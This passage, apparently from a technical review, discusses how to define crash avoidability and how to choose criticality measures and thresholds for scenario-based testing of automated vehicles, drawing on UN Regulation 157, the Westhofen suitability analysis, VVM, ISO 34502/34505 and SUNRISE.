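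Nishiyama and colleagues do not recommend the method for near misses. In many of the near misses they replayed with an oncoming car turning across the ego vehicle's path, the ego vehicle was already yielding correctly to a driver who turned without slowing down. Rerunning these cases with a different planner would be uninformative, because the ego vehicle had done nothing wrong. The method can sort crashes by whether they were avoidable, but a tester needs another function to find near misses caused by the system.

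### Alternative futures at every moment

Rewinding examines one moment before one crash, whereas *How unsafe was the scenario?* (2025), a paper from Eindhoven University of Technology, proposes a measure for the whole run. The measure uses a reference vehicle that follows the ego vehicle's recorded path, along with the other trajectories this vehicle could feasibly have taken along the way. It expresses how close the ego vehicle came to a collision in both time and space. Calculating it requires the finished recording because it depends on the later movements of the other road users. The paper applies the measure to an intersection and a stretch of highway.

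Counting the other courses a vehicle could have taken without crashing distinguishes runs that have the same smallest distance. Passing a parked car with 1 m to spare is harmless when the neighbouring lane is free and the road ahead is clear. It is far more dangerous with a lorry alongside and another car braking ahead, because most other courses would have ended in a crash. Using a reference vehicle also makes the result depend less on the system under test, which may have had good options and not used them.

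The Eindhoven paper interprets hazard as closeness to a collision, which differs from avoidability. A search that only minimizes the number of safe alternatives will end at runs that have none. To find avoidable crashes, a tester would also have to require that safe alternatives existed at some earlier moment.

*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* describes a study that used a method for guaranteeing, before the run, that a collision can be avoided. The method calculates a set of states in which the ego vehicle always has some action that keeps it within the set, as long as other road users' behaviour stays within given limits. Collisions are therefore avoidable in every scenario that starts inside the set and respects the limits. However, the calculation needs a complete model of the vehicle and its surroundings, and the guarantee covers only what the model includes.

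### The reference driver in UN Regulation 157

Regulators need a definition of avoidability that gives every manufacturer the same answer, and one solution is to specify the driver the system is compared with. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which take over the driving on highways. Its third annex describes two models of a "competent and careful" human driver. Manufacturers and authorities can use them to decide whether a crash was preventable when another car cuts in, when the car ahead brakes, or when the car ahead changes lanes to reveal a slower one. Both models can brake but not steer.

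*Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) gives the cut-in values from the 2023 text of the regulation. The first model driver begins to perceive the cut-in when the other car is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its own lane. Perceiving the risk takes 0.4 s, and the delay before braking is another 0.75 s. The driver then brakes if TTC is below 2 s, and braking builds up to 7.6 m/s² over 0.6 s.

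Suppose the ego vehicle is again travelling at 25 m/s and the other car at 15 m/s, but the gap is 22 m when the other car leaves the central zone of its lane.

1. In the 1.15 s before the model driver brakes, the gap shrinks by 11.5 m to 10.5 m.
2. TTC is now 1.05 s, so the driver brakes.
3. While the braking builds up, the closing speed falls from 10 to 7.7 m/s and the gap shrinks by another 5.5 m.
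4. Full braking removes the remaining closing speed within 3.9 m, which leaves about 1 m between the cars.

The model driver avoids the crash, so a lane keeping system that crashes here has failed. If the gap is 20 m, the model driver hits the other car at about 3.8 m/s, and the crash counts as unpreventable. The limit between the two depends mostly on the assumed delay:

| Reference driver | Delay | Braking | Smallest gap without a crash |
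|---|---|---|---|
| First UN model | 1.15 s | 7.6 m/s², built up over 0.6 s | 21.0 m |
| Same model, faster reaction | 0.5 s | the same | 14.5 m |
| Instant full braking | none | 8 m/s² | 6.3 m |

The difficult cases are gaps between 14.5 m and 21 m, where an automated system that reacts within half a second can prevent the crash but the UN driver cannot. An approval authority may reasonably excuse a system that crashes in these cases, because no careful human would have done better. An engineer should still want the run reported, since the system is slower than it needs to be. Criticality functions for approval and development can therefore use different reference drivers.

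With these values, the model driver cannot avoid a crash if the closing speed is above about 26 m/s, however early the other car moved over, because it waits until TTC falls below 2 s. For example, an ego vehicle at 130 km/h approaches a car travelling at 30 km/h in its lane at about 28 m/s. A real driver would have started to slow down long before TTC fell to 2 s.

Olleja and colleagues compared both models with human drivers. They reconstructed 38 near-crashes from the SHRP 2 driving study in which another car cut in and the driver braked in time, and put each model in the driver's place. The first model braked later than the human driver in 27 cases and crashed in three of them. It braked earlier in seven and did not respond in four. The second model, which adjusts its braking to the level of danger, braked earlier than the human in 28 cases and later in ten, and never crashed. Olleja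 and colleagues conclude that the first model does not behave like a competent and careful driver and that the second may be overly careful.

Near-crashes are events in which the driver avoided a collision, so the comparison favours the humans. The bias is probably small, because the sample was drawn from 685 events extracted by an earlier study, only three of which were crashes. The sample also excludes drivers who were distracted or who steered instead of braking. The comparison still shows that, under the regulation's first model, an automated system would be excused for crashes that ordinary volunteers prevented.

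The regulation is still changing. The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to it and amendment notices in every year from 2021 to 2026. A supplement adopted in June 2025 dealt mainly with lane changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157* also lists a November 2025 proposal to adapt existing UN regulations to vehicles with automated driving systems. In May 2026, the United Kingdom proposed a clearer general requirement that an activated system must not cause "reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions" (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2026). That wording makes the choice of reference driver more important, because whether a collision was preventable is judged against that driver.

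Manufacturers also use their own reference drivers. In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, Kusano, Beatty and colleagues compare Waymo's system with a model of an unimpaired driver who has their eyes on the conflict, fitted to data on human driving. They use the model for conflicts that other road users start and that require urgent evasive action. Fitting the model to data should avoid some of the problems that Olleja and colleagues found in the UN values, but the result then depends on which drivers and situations the data contain.

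### How much the share of avoidable crashes depends on the rule

Some papers on test generators now report the share of generated crashes that were avoidable, which depends heavily on the rule for counting a crash as avoidable. *Teach-to-Crash* compares three methods in the CARLA simulator: ChatScene, in which a language model writes scenarios from descriptions; PAFOT, a genetic algorithm; and its own pair of cooperating language models. It samples the last two seconds before each collision and counts the collision as avoidable if, at any sampled moment, the ego vehicle had at least 5 m of space to the side or more clear road ahead than its stopping distance.

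| Method | Avoidable share, ego at 60 mph | Avoidable share, ego at 48 mph |
|---|---|---|
| ChatScene | 24% | 79% |
| PAFOT | 31% | 31% |
| *Teach-to-Crash* | 40% | 80% |

The rule may explain part of the difference between the columns. At 60 mph (26.8 m/s), a car covers 53.6 m in two seconds and needs 56.8 m to stop under the paper's assumptions. If it hits a stationary obstacle without braking, the rule counts the crash as unavoidable unless there was space to the side. At 48 mph, it covers 42.9 m and needs only 36.9 m, so the same crash counts as avoidable. Most of the other cars in these tests were moving, and PAFOT's share did not change, so the rule cannot explain the whole difference.

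The rule can also misclassify individual crashes. If another car hits the ego vehicle from behind while the road ahead is clear, the rule classifies the collision as avoidable, even though braking would have made it worse. A tester would have to exclude rear collisions to prevent this.

The comparison between methods is also uneven, because the language model that writes scenarios for *Teach-to-Crash* is instructed to prefer avoidable collisions, and its prompts include the avoidability results of recent runs. At 60 mph, the standard deviation of its share of avoidable collisions between repetitions was 18 percentage points, twice its lead over PAFOT. The paper calls the measure a proxy and weak evidence that a crash exposes a correctable fault.

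In some tests the filter makes little difference. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent driving models on real camera images with a pedestrian or a stationary car inserted where the front of the ego vehicle was 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 s later in the original recording. It compared each model's planned path with and without the object in view, and measured how much the share of safe plans rose when the model could see the object.

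A sample counts as unavoidable if no constant braking of up to 8 m/s² along the recorded path could prevent the collision. Unavoidable samples occurred only at 0.5 s, where they made up 22% of the samples from one dataset and 28% from the other. The formula for a stationary obstacle gives similar results. With no reaction time, the highest speed at which braking can prevent the collision is 8 m/s (29 km/h) at 0.5 s and 16 m/s (58 km/h) at 1 s, and none of the recorded cars was going faster than 40 km/h.

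Removing the unavoidable samples changed the results by at most 0.2 percentage points, because the models hardly reacted at 0.5 s and gained at most 0.67 points there. Removing these samples divides a model's gain by the share of samples that remains. With 23% removed, a gain of 0.67 points becomes 0.87, and a gain of 60 points would become 78. A tester who compares weak systems can therefore leave the filter out, but without it a very good system would appear to fail on about a quarter of the samples.

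The result also depends on a reference driver who reacts instantly. If that driver needed 1.15 s to react, as in the first UN model, the collision would be unavoidable in every sample with a stationary object at 0.5 s or 1 s, and in those at 1.5 s above about 20 km/h. This change alone would leave half of the benchmark without fair tests.

### When the danger began

All of these methods need a starting point, and the choice can determine whether a collision counts as avoidable. In the earlier example, a pedestrian steps out 5 m ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s, and braking from that moment cannot prevent the crash. But if the pedestrian came out from behind a bus at a stop, a careful driver would have slowed down before reaching it. A car travelling at 8.9 m/s (32 km/h) that brakes instantly at 8 m/s² can stop within 5 m. A function that starts its assessment when the pedestrian appears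 will exclude this run, so testers will not find out from it that the system drives too fast past stopped buses.

A late starting point can also excuse the ego vehicle for a situation it created. Suppose it pulls out in front of a much faster lorry, with cars on both sides, and the lorry hits it three seconds later. If the window starts two seconds before the impact, the ego vehicle may already have no way out, and the window excludes its mistake, which was the lane change.

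Every crash becomes avoidable if the tester goes back far enough, so starting earlier does not solve the problem. Nishiyama and colleagues kept their window short because an earlier restart could change the planner's course and lead to a different situation. For cut-ins, the UN model has a definite starting point, the moment when the other car leaves the centre of its lane. There is no equivalent for a hidden pedestrian, so someone has to decide which clues a careful driver would have noticed, such as a bus stop, a ball on the road or a row of parked cars.

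A tester can rewind each crash several times, for example by 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and record the latest point from which the reference driver still avoids the collision. If the driver can avoid it from one second before impact, the system probably reacted far too late or not at all. If the driver can avoid it only from eight seconds before, the fault is more likely to lie in the system's speed or choice of lane. This gives a search more score levels to compare than a yes-or-no filter. It also multiplies the number of simulations for each crash, so it is practical mainly in simulators that can save a state and continue from it, such as the one used by Tuncali and Fainekos.

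## Choosing measures from a catalogue by written requirements

Each of these ways of scoring a test works in some scenarios and fails in others. One response is to choose measures for each job by a written procedure, instead of looking for a single best measure, so that other people can check and dispute the choice.

In their 2022 review, Westhofen and colleagues set out a procedure for choosing measures, called a suitability analysis, which starts from the measure's purpose. On highways, TTC can reliably warn an emergency braking system and pick out interesting moments in large sets of recordings, though it will miss some. Westhofen and colleagues advise against relying on it alone at urban intersections. De Gelder, Singh and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* that no general, objective criticality measure exists for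 all scenarios.

### What a tester should know about a measure

The suitability analysis describes measures by eleven properties. Westhofen and colleagues go through all of them for time-to-brake.

| Property | Meaning | Time-to-brake |
|---|---|---|
| Run-time capability | whether a program can calculate it during the drive | yes |
| Target values | thresholds that research or standards suggest for this use | 0.4, 0.6 and 1 s, for different uses |
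| Subject type | whose behaviour it can rate | cars with human or automated drivers, but not cyclists or pedestrians |
| Scenario type | situations in which it gives useful values | those where the prediction contains a collision for long enough |
| Inputs | data it needs | position and shape of both road users, and a model of how the ego vehicle brakes |
| Output scale | whether its values are categories, an order or true quantities | a time, or minus infinity when braking is too late |
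| Reliability | whether a slight change in the scene changes the value only slightly | high only if the prediction finds collisions reliably |
| Validity | how closely it reflects the probability and severity of an accident | as good as the prediction |
| Sensitivity | share of critical situations that it marks | falls when the prediction misses a collision |
| Specificity | share of uncritical situations that it leaves unmarked | high for human drivers, possibly lower for automated ones |
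| Prediction model | how far ahead it looks, and at how many possible futures | no fixed limit, one future |

Reliability usually means that repeated measurements agree. A deterministic simulator gives the same result every time, so Westhofen and colleagues instead check how much a measure changes when the scene changes slightly. Time-to-brake fails this test in the earlier parked-car example, where a tiny turn made it jump to infinity.

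Two of the last three rows depend on the use as well as on the measure. Time-to-brake has a lower specificity for automated vehicles because they may still be able to swerve when braking is too late, which human drivers seldom do. The thresholds were also chosen for different purposes. One group used 0.4 s to decide whether emergency braking was still workable, and others used 1 s to sort scenarios into critical and uncritical ones. Westhofen and colleagues warn that using 0.4 s to filter a large set of recordings could miss too many critical moments.

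### Five steps

With these properties to hand, the tester works through five steps:

1. Decide which properties matter for the job, and write a requirement for each.
2. Put the requirements in order of importance.
3. Rate every available measure on those properties, together with the prediction models it could use.
4. Take the most important requirement, discard every measure that fails it, and cross the requirement off.
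5. Repeat step 4 until the requirements or the measures run out.

Any measures that remain after the tester has applied every requirement are suitable. If none remain, the tester can conclude that no measure suits the job, relax the requirements, or add measures to the catalogue and start again.

The order of the requirements does not affect which measures remain, because a measure has to meet all of them. If no measure does, the order shows which requirements the tester cares least about and could relax. Ordering could also save work if the tester rated measures against each requirement only on reaching it, but the procedure as written has the tester rate them all beforehand.

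### Forty-three measures for one left turn

Westhofen and colleagues demonstrate the steps on an unprotected left turn. The ego vehicle comes from the south arm of a four-arm intersection and turns left across the path of a car coming from the north, which may have a human driver. The testing tool draws random values for two parameters, simulates each test case and scores it with the chosen measure. It then fits a regression model that predicts the score from the parameters, and searches that model for the most critical combinations of values. The example assumes a limited budget, so simple physical predictions such as constant velocity are preferable.

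The catalogue offers 43 measures, and there are seven requirements. In order of importance, they remove the following:

| Requirement | Measures removed | Measures left |
|---|---|---|
| Rates the danger between two road vehicles | 3 | 40 |
| Works for unprotected left turns at urban intersections | 16 | 24 |
| Gives values that can be put in order | 2 | 22 |
| Has high validity | 7 | 15 |
| Has medium to high reliability | 0 | 15 |
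| Needs only inputs that the simulator provides | none stated | 15 |
| Suits automated vehicles | 1 | 14 |

The first requirement removes three measures made for pedestrians, such as time to zebra, which concerns a car's approach to a pedestrian crossing.

The second requirement accounts for most of the exclusions. It rules out six measures, including headway, because they are mainly for car-following or highways. It rules out eight more, including TTC, its two exposure versions and time-to-brake, because they need a predicted collision, and in a left turn a simple prediction may not contain one for long enough. It also rules out delta-v, the change in a car's speed during a crash, because it applies only to collisions.

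The sixteenth measure is harder to identify. Westhofen and colleagues name time to accident, which needs a moment of evasive action that some runs will not have. Time to accident is not one of their 43 measures, but conflict severity is, and its formula uses time to accident. Conflict severity is also missing from the final list, so it was presumably removed at this point.

The third requirement removes two measures with only yes-or-no values. One records whether a crash happened, and the other whether a situation is dangerous under RSS. RSS is removed because the catalogue lists its yes-or-no version. The margin and the robustness value come from the same formulas and give ordered values, so a tester who listed them separately would keep them at this step.

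The validity requirement removes seven measures that may be valid elsewhere but, in the view of Westhofen and colleagues, are not valid enough for this scenario:

- The distance of closest encounter takes too little account of the turning car's state, such as its speed.
- Encroachment time, which concerns how long the turning car occupies the conflict area, does not model the oncoming car.
- Worst-time-to-collision and the proportion of stopping distance cannot tell a harmless pass from a close one well enough.
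- The time to closest encounter marks a moment that may not be dangerous at all.
- Two measures based on potential functions, one of them from the Safety Force Field, leave too much uncertainty about their validity.

The reliability requirement changes nothing, because no remaining measure has low reliability. Westhofen and colleagues do not discuss the requirement about inputs again. The last one removes accepted gap size, since nobody has a suitable model of the gaps that automated vehicles accept. The remaining 14 measures are:

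| Unit | Measures |
|---|---|
| Acceleration | required acceleration along the lane, across it, and overall |
| Jerk (how fast acceleration changes) | jerk along the lane and across it |
| Time | post-encroachment time, predicted encroachment time |
| None | brake threat number, steer threat number |
| Energy | conflict index |
| Probability | crash potential index, and three other estimates of the collision probability |

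Required deceleration and the brake threat number remain in the selection, although they drop to zero when a simple prediction contains no collision, the same weakness that ruled out TTC. The crash potential index also has this problem because it is based on required deceleration. Applying the second requirement strictly would probably remove all three.

The two jerk measures have a different fault. If the ego vehicle does not detect the oncoming car and turns smoothly in front of it, its jerk stays low until impact. A search for high jerk would therefore avoid this kind of failure and favour runs in which the ego vehicle detected the danger and braked abruptly.

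Because the procedure rates each measure alone, it can also discard one that works well when paired with another. The objection to the distance of closest encounter is that it ignores speed. OpenSBT's pedestrian example addresses a similar problem by adding speed as a second objective. Westhofen and colleagues allow for combining measures in one case, noting that a tester could later bring back delta-v and multiply another measure by it.

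The procedure produces a set of 14 measures but doesn't specify how to turn them into one fitness function. Westhofen and colleagues suggest combining some of them, possibly after adding up their values over time. A weighted sum would need weights for quantities as different as seconds and probabilities. Keeping all 14 as separate objectives would not work either. If they were independent, one run would beat another on all of them only about once in 16,000 comparisons, so nearly every run would be on the Pareto front. The real measures overlap, so the problem is less extreme, but a tester would still have to pick two or three.

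### What a search needs, and what a verdict needs

The left turn is one job, and different jobs call for different properties. Westhofen and colleagues therefore list the requirements for eleven common uses of criticality measures. Two of these uses correspond closely to fitness functions and criticality functions:

| Property | Search-based testing | Pass-or-fail criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | not needed | needed |
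| Output | values in an order | two categories are enough |
| Reliability | high | high |
| Validity | high | high |
| Sensitivity | high | high |
| Specificity | medium | medium |
| Prediction model | not needed for completed runs | depends on the test case |

A search needs a measure that can rank runs, but it needs no threshold because it looks for the most extreme value. The measure must be highly reliable, because jumps in its value can send the algorithm in the wrong direction, and highly sensitive, so that it leads the algorithm to the relevant test cases. Specificity can be lower, since a false alarm wastes simulation time but does not make the car less safe. It can also be lower for a verdict, where a false alarm wastes an engineer's time but a missed failure may reach the road.

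The left-turn example follows the row for a related use, choosing test cases to represent a scenario. Medium reliability is enough for this use because extra samples can compensate, but specificity should be high because uncritical test cases are useless as representatives. A tester using the 14 measures in a search would have to check them again, because Westhofen and colleagues establish only that none of them has low reliability, and some might not reach "high".

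The requirements in the row for search-based testing also contradict each other, because they call for high sensitivity without a threshold. Sensitivity is the share of critical situations that a measure classifies as critical, and this classification needs a threshold. One way to resolve this is to calculate sensitivity and specificity for every possible threshold and judge the measure by the whole curve, which requires a set of runs already labelled as critical or uncritical.

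### Ratings that rest on judgement

Few such labelled sets exist, and most of the ratings do not come from measurements, as Westhofen and colleagues acknowledge. They assembled the list of measures from their own experience instead of a systematic literature search, and they call their table of requirements a set of hypotheses open to debate. For many entries they found no published evidence and relied on expert judgement. They ask for quantitative studies with simulated and real data to confirm or refute the ratings. They did not run the left-turn simulations, so the example shows how to carry out the procedure but provides no evidence that the 14 selected measures find better tests than the other 29.

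The online catalogue that accompanies the review, *Criticality Metrics for Automated Vehicles*, gives each measure's formula and properties, and anyone can propose corrections. The catalogue states that users must analyse their specific application in detail before using any of the measures.

Predicted encroachment time, one of the 14 remaining measures, shows why such an analysis is needed. It compares only the predicted arrival times, so two cars that are both 20 s from the crossing point get a difference of zero. This is the most critical value possible, although either driver has plenty of time to slow down. A fitness function that scores a run by its most critical moment would give this run the top score even if one car then yielded comfortably.

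A scaled version, which one of the groups behind the review had already proposed in 2021, takes the difference of the squared times, so that the same difference counts for less when the cars are far away. With arrival times of 20 s and 21 s, the value rises from 1 to 41. With exactly equal times, it is still zero. A later version by Fehnker replaces any difference below one second with one second and multiplies it by the shorter arrival time, which gives 20 for two cars that are both 20 s away. (Close to the crossing point, other rules apply.)

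### What the VVM project added

Fehnker's version appears in the most substantial follow-up to the suitability analysis, a report from VVM, a German research project on testing automated vehicles in cities that Bosch and BMW coordinated. The report shares several authors with the 2022 review. *Advances on the Criticality Analysis for Automated Driving Systems* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to replace some of the judgement about thresholds with data.

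An expert, or preferably a large group of people, first labels a set of runs as critical or uncritical. The tester then tries one threshold after another and records the sensitivity and specificity of each. Plotting them gives the curve that a threshold-free comparison needs. To get a single threshold, Neurohr and colleagues maximise Youden's $J$:

$$J = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1$$

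A measure that marks runs at random scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

In one example, the best TTC threshold was 0.24, presumably in seconds, with a sensitivity of 0.71 and a specificity of about 0.94. Commonly used thresholds are between 1 and 3 s. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, a TTC of 0.24 s corresponds to a gap of 2.4 m, so a 2 s limit would flag many runs in this scenario that are labelled harmless.

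Youden's $J$ gives both kinds of error the same weight, whereas sensitivity comes first in the 2022 requirements. In a set of 1,000 runs of which 100 are critical, the threshold of 0.24 would find 71 critical runs, miss 29 and wrongly mark 54 others. A threshold with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6 would miss only 10 but wrongly mark 360. The method would reject this second threshold because its $J$ is 0.5 instead of 0.65, but a tester who can check all 450 marked runs might prefer it. Before choosing a threshold, the tester has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each critical run that would otherwise be missed.

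The labels also depend on judgement. Neurohr and colleagues suggest asking many people how critical a scenario felt. Comparing a measure with these labels tests whether it agrees with human impressions, but their definition of validity refers to the actual probability and severity of accidents. The two can differ, for example when an automated car brakes earlier than the people labelling the runs would, or fails to see something they consider obvious.

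Many of the catalogue's measures predict movement along lanes, so the program first has to assign each road user to a lane. According to Neurohr and colleagues, Schneider and others found that such measures produce both false alarms and misses in complex urban traffic if the map contains only fixed lanes.

The project also developed its own measures. MerLin surrounds each road user with a bell-shaped hill, stretched in the direction of travel, and uses the overlap of the hills as the criticality. It needs only positions and velocities. For the Evasion Threat Metrics, a program predicts the paths the ego vehicle could still take by braking, steering or both, within the limits of the actuators and the available grip. It assumes that the other road user continues at constant velocity. The score is the smallest distance to the other road user if the ego vehicle can avoid a collision, and the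 probability of injury if it cannot.

That second measure addresses a problem with RSS margins, which can rank uneventful tailgating as worse than a crash. It ranks every unavoidable collision above every avoidable one, and more harmful collisions above less harmful ones. But its results depend on when the prediction starts, as with all tests of avoidability, and it needs an injury model that fits the type of road user. The report's example uses a model for cars hitting pedestrians.

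Westhofen and colleagues had suggested looking further back in the chain of causes. Most measures detect symptoms just before a possible accident, such as small gaps and hard braking. Fog, a confusing road layout or a driver who ignores a red light would reveal the danger earlier. VVM collected such influencing factors in a database, which held 299 of them by March 2022. These factors can help a tester decide which parameterized scenarios to search. They are not measures, because a tester cannot judge how dangerous a particular run was from the presence of a parked lorry that hides a pedestrian.

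### What the ISO standards settle

ISO 34502 (International Organization for Standardization, 2022), a framework for evaluating safety on limited-access highways, also defines critical scenarios by such influencing factors. Under the standard, a scenario is critical if it includes at least one risk factor, which is anything in the scenario that makes harm more likely or more severe. By this definition, a cut-in on a wet road is critical before anyone has run the test, and it stays critical even if the ego vehicle handles it with 50 m to spare. A criticality function as used in search-based testing might mark none of that scenario's runs as critical.

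The two meanings of "critical" are compatible as long as it is clear which one applies in a test report. "All critical scenarios passed" is a good result under the ISO definition, but it is a contradiction if "critical" refers to runs that crossed a failure threshold.

ISO 34502 also defines a hazardous scenario, in which harm occurs unless something other than the automated system prevents it. This definition is closer to a pass/fail judgement of a run. If the ego vehicle pulls out in front of a lorry and only the lorry driver's hard braking prevents a crash, the scenario is hazardous, even though the smallest distance between the vehicles may look acceptable. A tester could check for this in a simulator by rerunning the test with a lorry driver who does not react.

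The framework searches scenarios for risk factors with as little reference to the system as possible, so that the results can be used for several systems. However, ISO notes that the parameter values that make a risk factor most dangerous still depend on the system, for example on the number and position of its sensors. This supports Hauer and Holzmüller's advice to repeat the search for each system.

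ISO 34505, published in June 2025, is the standard most relevant to choosing a fitness function. According to its public abstract, it describes methods and criteria for evaluating test cases, such as frequency, criticality and complexity (ISO, 2025). It applies to systems at Level 3 and above, which do all the driving under certain conditions, so it does not cover automatic emergency braking on its own in a human-driven car. It also defines a test case more broadly than search-based testing does, including the test platform, the steps and the expected results as well as the scenario, so the pass-or-fail rule is part of the test case.

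The full text costs 159 Swiss francs. The free preview from ISO (2025) contains the table of contents and the introduction. Neither these nor the abstract names a particular measure or threshold. The contents list a clause on scenario priority and an annex on sorting tests by several criteria. The annex is informative, so it offers guidance but sets no requirements. Another clause compares the test case as specified with the test as executed. This comparison should reveal a missing lane change, which the 2019 templates penalise during the search.

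Sorting scenarios by both frequency and criticality is difficult because the most critical scenarios are usually rare. Suppose an ordinary cut-in happens once per hour of driving and the system crashes in one in 100,000 of them. A very tight cut-in happens once in 10,000 hours, and the system crashes in one in ten. Both cause one crash per 100,000 hours. Sorting by criticality puts the tight cut-in first, sorting by frequency puts the ordinary one first, and sorting by expected crashes ranks them equally.

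The expected number of crashes, weighted by severity, is a reasonable way to combine the criteria. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes such a calculation, which multiplies the frequency of each scenario by the probability and consequences of a crash and adds up the results. It requires crash probabilities, which a low TTC does not provide. To estimate them, the tester has to simulate many runs that are representative of real traffic, including the uneventful runs that a search would skip.

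Regulations sometimes specify which measure to use. Op den Camp and de Gelder point to UN Regulation 157, which often gives both the measure and the reference value for its specific requirements on following distance, so each test passes or fails. The regulation gives no strict measure for its general requirement to avoid foreseeable and preventable collisions, or for softer requirements such as stable motion within the lane. A tester needs a catalogue only for these general and soft requirements.

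The United Nations working party responsible for automated vehicles is also developing a wider test framework that combines simulation, test tracks, road tests and audits, but the framework does not provide the methods or tools to carry it out. Op den Camp and de Gelder say that clear acceptance criteria are still needed, and describe one attempt to obtain them in which expert assessors record their opinion of a human driver's performance during a drive and researchers derive acceptable ranges from those opinions. So far the method is a proof of concept for keeping distance on highways.

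### Six kinds of scenario measure

The European project SUNRISE, which ended its work on a safety assurance framework with a review of measures, places criticality among five other things worth measuring. In that review, de Gelder and colleagues distinguish six kinds:

| Kind | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | whether a scenario description has all the necessary information | a check that a simulator can run the file |
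| Criticality | the danger in a scenario | TTC |
| Coverage | how much of the system's operating conditions the scenarios include | share of predefined situations tested |
| Diversity | how much the scenarios differ | average difference from existing scenarios |
| Exposure | how often a scenario occurs on the road | encounters per hour of driving |
| Complexity | how hard a scenario is for a driver or system | unpredictability of the other road users |

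Criticality does not always increase with complexity. A stationary lorry on an empty road is a simple scenario but becomes highly critical if the ego vehicle does not brake, while a crowded roundabout at walking pace is complex but may never become dangerous.

Exposure can affect a search before it starts by determining the parameter ranges. Regulation 157 covers only reasonably foreseeable collisions, and de Gelder and colleagues describe how Nakamura and others quantified this for cut-ins by fitting a probability distribution to each parameter and treating the range containing 99% of the distribution as foreseeable. The method assumes the parameters are independent, so with three parameters, about 97% of cut-ins would have all three values in range. If the parameters are related, the ranges will also include combinations that hardly ever occur, such as a tiny gap at a very high speed, and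 a search for the most dangerous test case will quickly find them. Later work replaced the independence assumption with distributions estimated more directly from the data.

In the SUNRISE framework, criticality measures help testers choose scenarios, decide whether to run them in simulation or on a track, and interpret the results. The pass/fail decision uses the objectives and criteria supplied with the test case, and criticality measures have no direct role in it. The framework therefore leaves the choice of criticality function to whoever wrote those objectives and criteria.

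De Gelder and colleagues' 2025 review notes that researchers have yet to validate many of the measures with real-world data, and that there is no agreed way to combine or standardise them. Increasing the diversity of a test set may make it less representative of real traffic, and nobody has worked out how to balance the two. A low coverage score may mean that tests are missing, or only that some combinations cannot occur, such as rain inside a tunnel. The gaps in the review are much like those that Westhofen and colleagues named in 2022, so the quantitative studies they asked for have not yet given testers a validated catalogue.

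### Evidence from industry

Companies helped write much of this guidance. Employees of Bosch and the engineering company AVL co-wrote the suitability analysis, and employees of Siemens and the test company IDIADA worked on the SUNRISE review. Their involvement shows that companies are interested in the question, but not that their test departments choose measures this way. Neither review surveys industrial testers about the measures they use or the guidelines they follow.

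The interviews by Song, Gao and colleagues come closer, but the answers are about how a company decides that it has tested enough. They mention requirements, measures and engineering judgement, and a company could give the same answers whether it had chosen its measures by working through a written list of requirements or had kept the ones its engineers already knew.

The VVM report describes CriSys, a program developed by the supplier ZF that reads runs from simulations or real drives and calculates several criticality measures for each time step. TTC, MerLin and a measure abbreviated as COP are built in, and users can connect others, as the project did with the Evasion Threat Metrics. Of the three built-in measures, only TTC appears by name among the 43 measures in the left-turn example, where the second requirement removed it.

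Sometimes a company's own requirement already determines the measure, so no selection is needed. In Sorokin and Kerscher's parking tests, for example, the industrial partner's distance rule set both the measure and the threshold.

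## How the same tests rank under different measures

A suitability analysis can leave several candidate measures, and these may rank the same tests very differently. In the following constructed example, a search has produced three car-following runs, and the table gives the values at the worst moment of each. In run A the ego vehicle rolls up to a stationary car, in run B it tailgates another car on a motorway, and in run C it closes fast on a slow lorry.

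| Run | Ego speed (m/s) | Speed ahead (m/s) | Gap (m) | Headway (s) | TTC (s) | Required deceleration (m/s²) | RSS margin (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.8 | 3.1 | −8.1 |
| B | 35 | 35 | 8 | 0.23 | infinite | 0 | −122.6 |
| C | 35 | 15 | 40 | 1.14 | 2.0 | 5.0 | −153.1 |

The RSS margins use the same response time, acceleration and braking values as the earlier worked example.

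| Measure | From most to least dangerous | The question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | A, B, C | How close did the vehicles come? |
| TTC | A, C, B | How soon would they collide if neither changed speed? |
| Headway | B, A, C | How soon would the ego vehicle reach the spot where the vehicle ahead is now? |
| Required deceleration | C, A, B | How hard must the ego vehicle brake? |
| RSS margin | C, B, A | How much room is missing if the vehicle ahead brakes hard? |

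Three runs can be ranked in six orders, and these five measures produce five of them. The proportion of stopping distance, which is the gap divided by the distance the ego vehicle needs to stop, gives the last one. With braking of 6 m/s², it is 1.9 for A, 0.08 for B and 0.39 for C, so the order is B, C, A.

Each order is reasonable. The worst outcome of run A is a collision at 18 km/h. Run B is harmless until the car ahead brakes, and then hardly anyone could react in time. Run C requires hard braking at once, but the ego vehicle will avoid a collision if it is already braking that hard. Which run is the best test depends on the kind of failure the engineer is looking for. A search that minimises TTC would discard B, while one that minimises headway would use it as a parent for the next batch.

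### What each threshold reports

The choice of measure also changes which tests count as violations. Only A violates a TTC limit of 1 s, only B violates a headway limit of 0.5 s, and only C violates a required deceleration limit of 4 m/s². All three violate RSS. If the tester drops the response time from RSS and assumes both vehicles brake at 8 m/s², as Ruan and colleagues did to guide their search, only C violates it.

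Published limits vary widely even for a single measure. *AgentDrive* (Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, 2026), a set of 300,000 driving scenarios written by language models, counts a run as unsafe if TTC falls below 0.5 s and as a near miss below 1 s. None of the three runs above would count as unsafe under this limit. Its prompts for writing scenarios set a minimum TTC of 4 s for easy ones, 2.5 s for medium ones and 1.5 s for hard ones. A run with a minimum TTC of 1.5 s therefore reaches the limit for a hard scenario, but the same software would not label it a near miss.

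One way to avoid picking a single limit is to try many. *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (2026) counts dangerous moments at seven TTC limits from 1 to 4 s and seven deceleration limits from 2 to 5 m/s². Of the constructed runs, A would count as dangerous at all seven TTC limits, C at four and B at none. Trying several limits shows which results depend on the limit, but B would not count as dangerous at any TTC limit.

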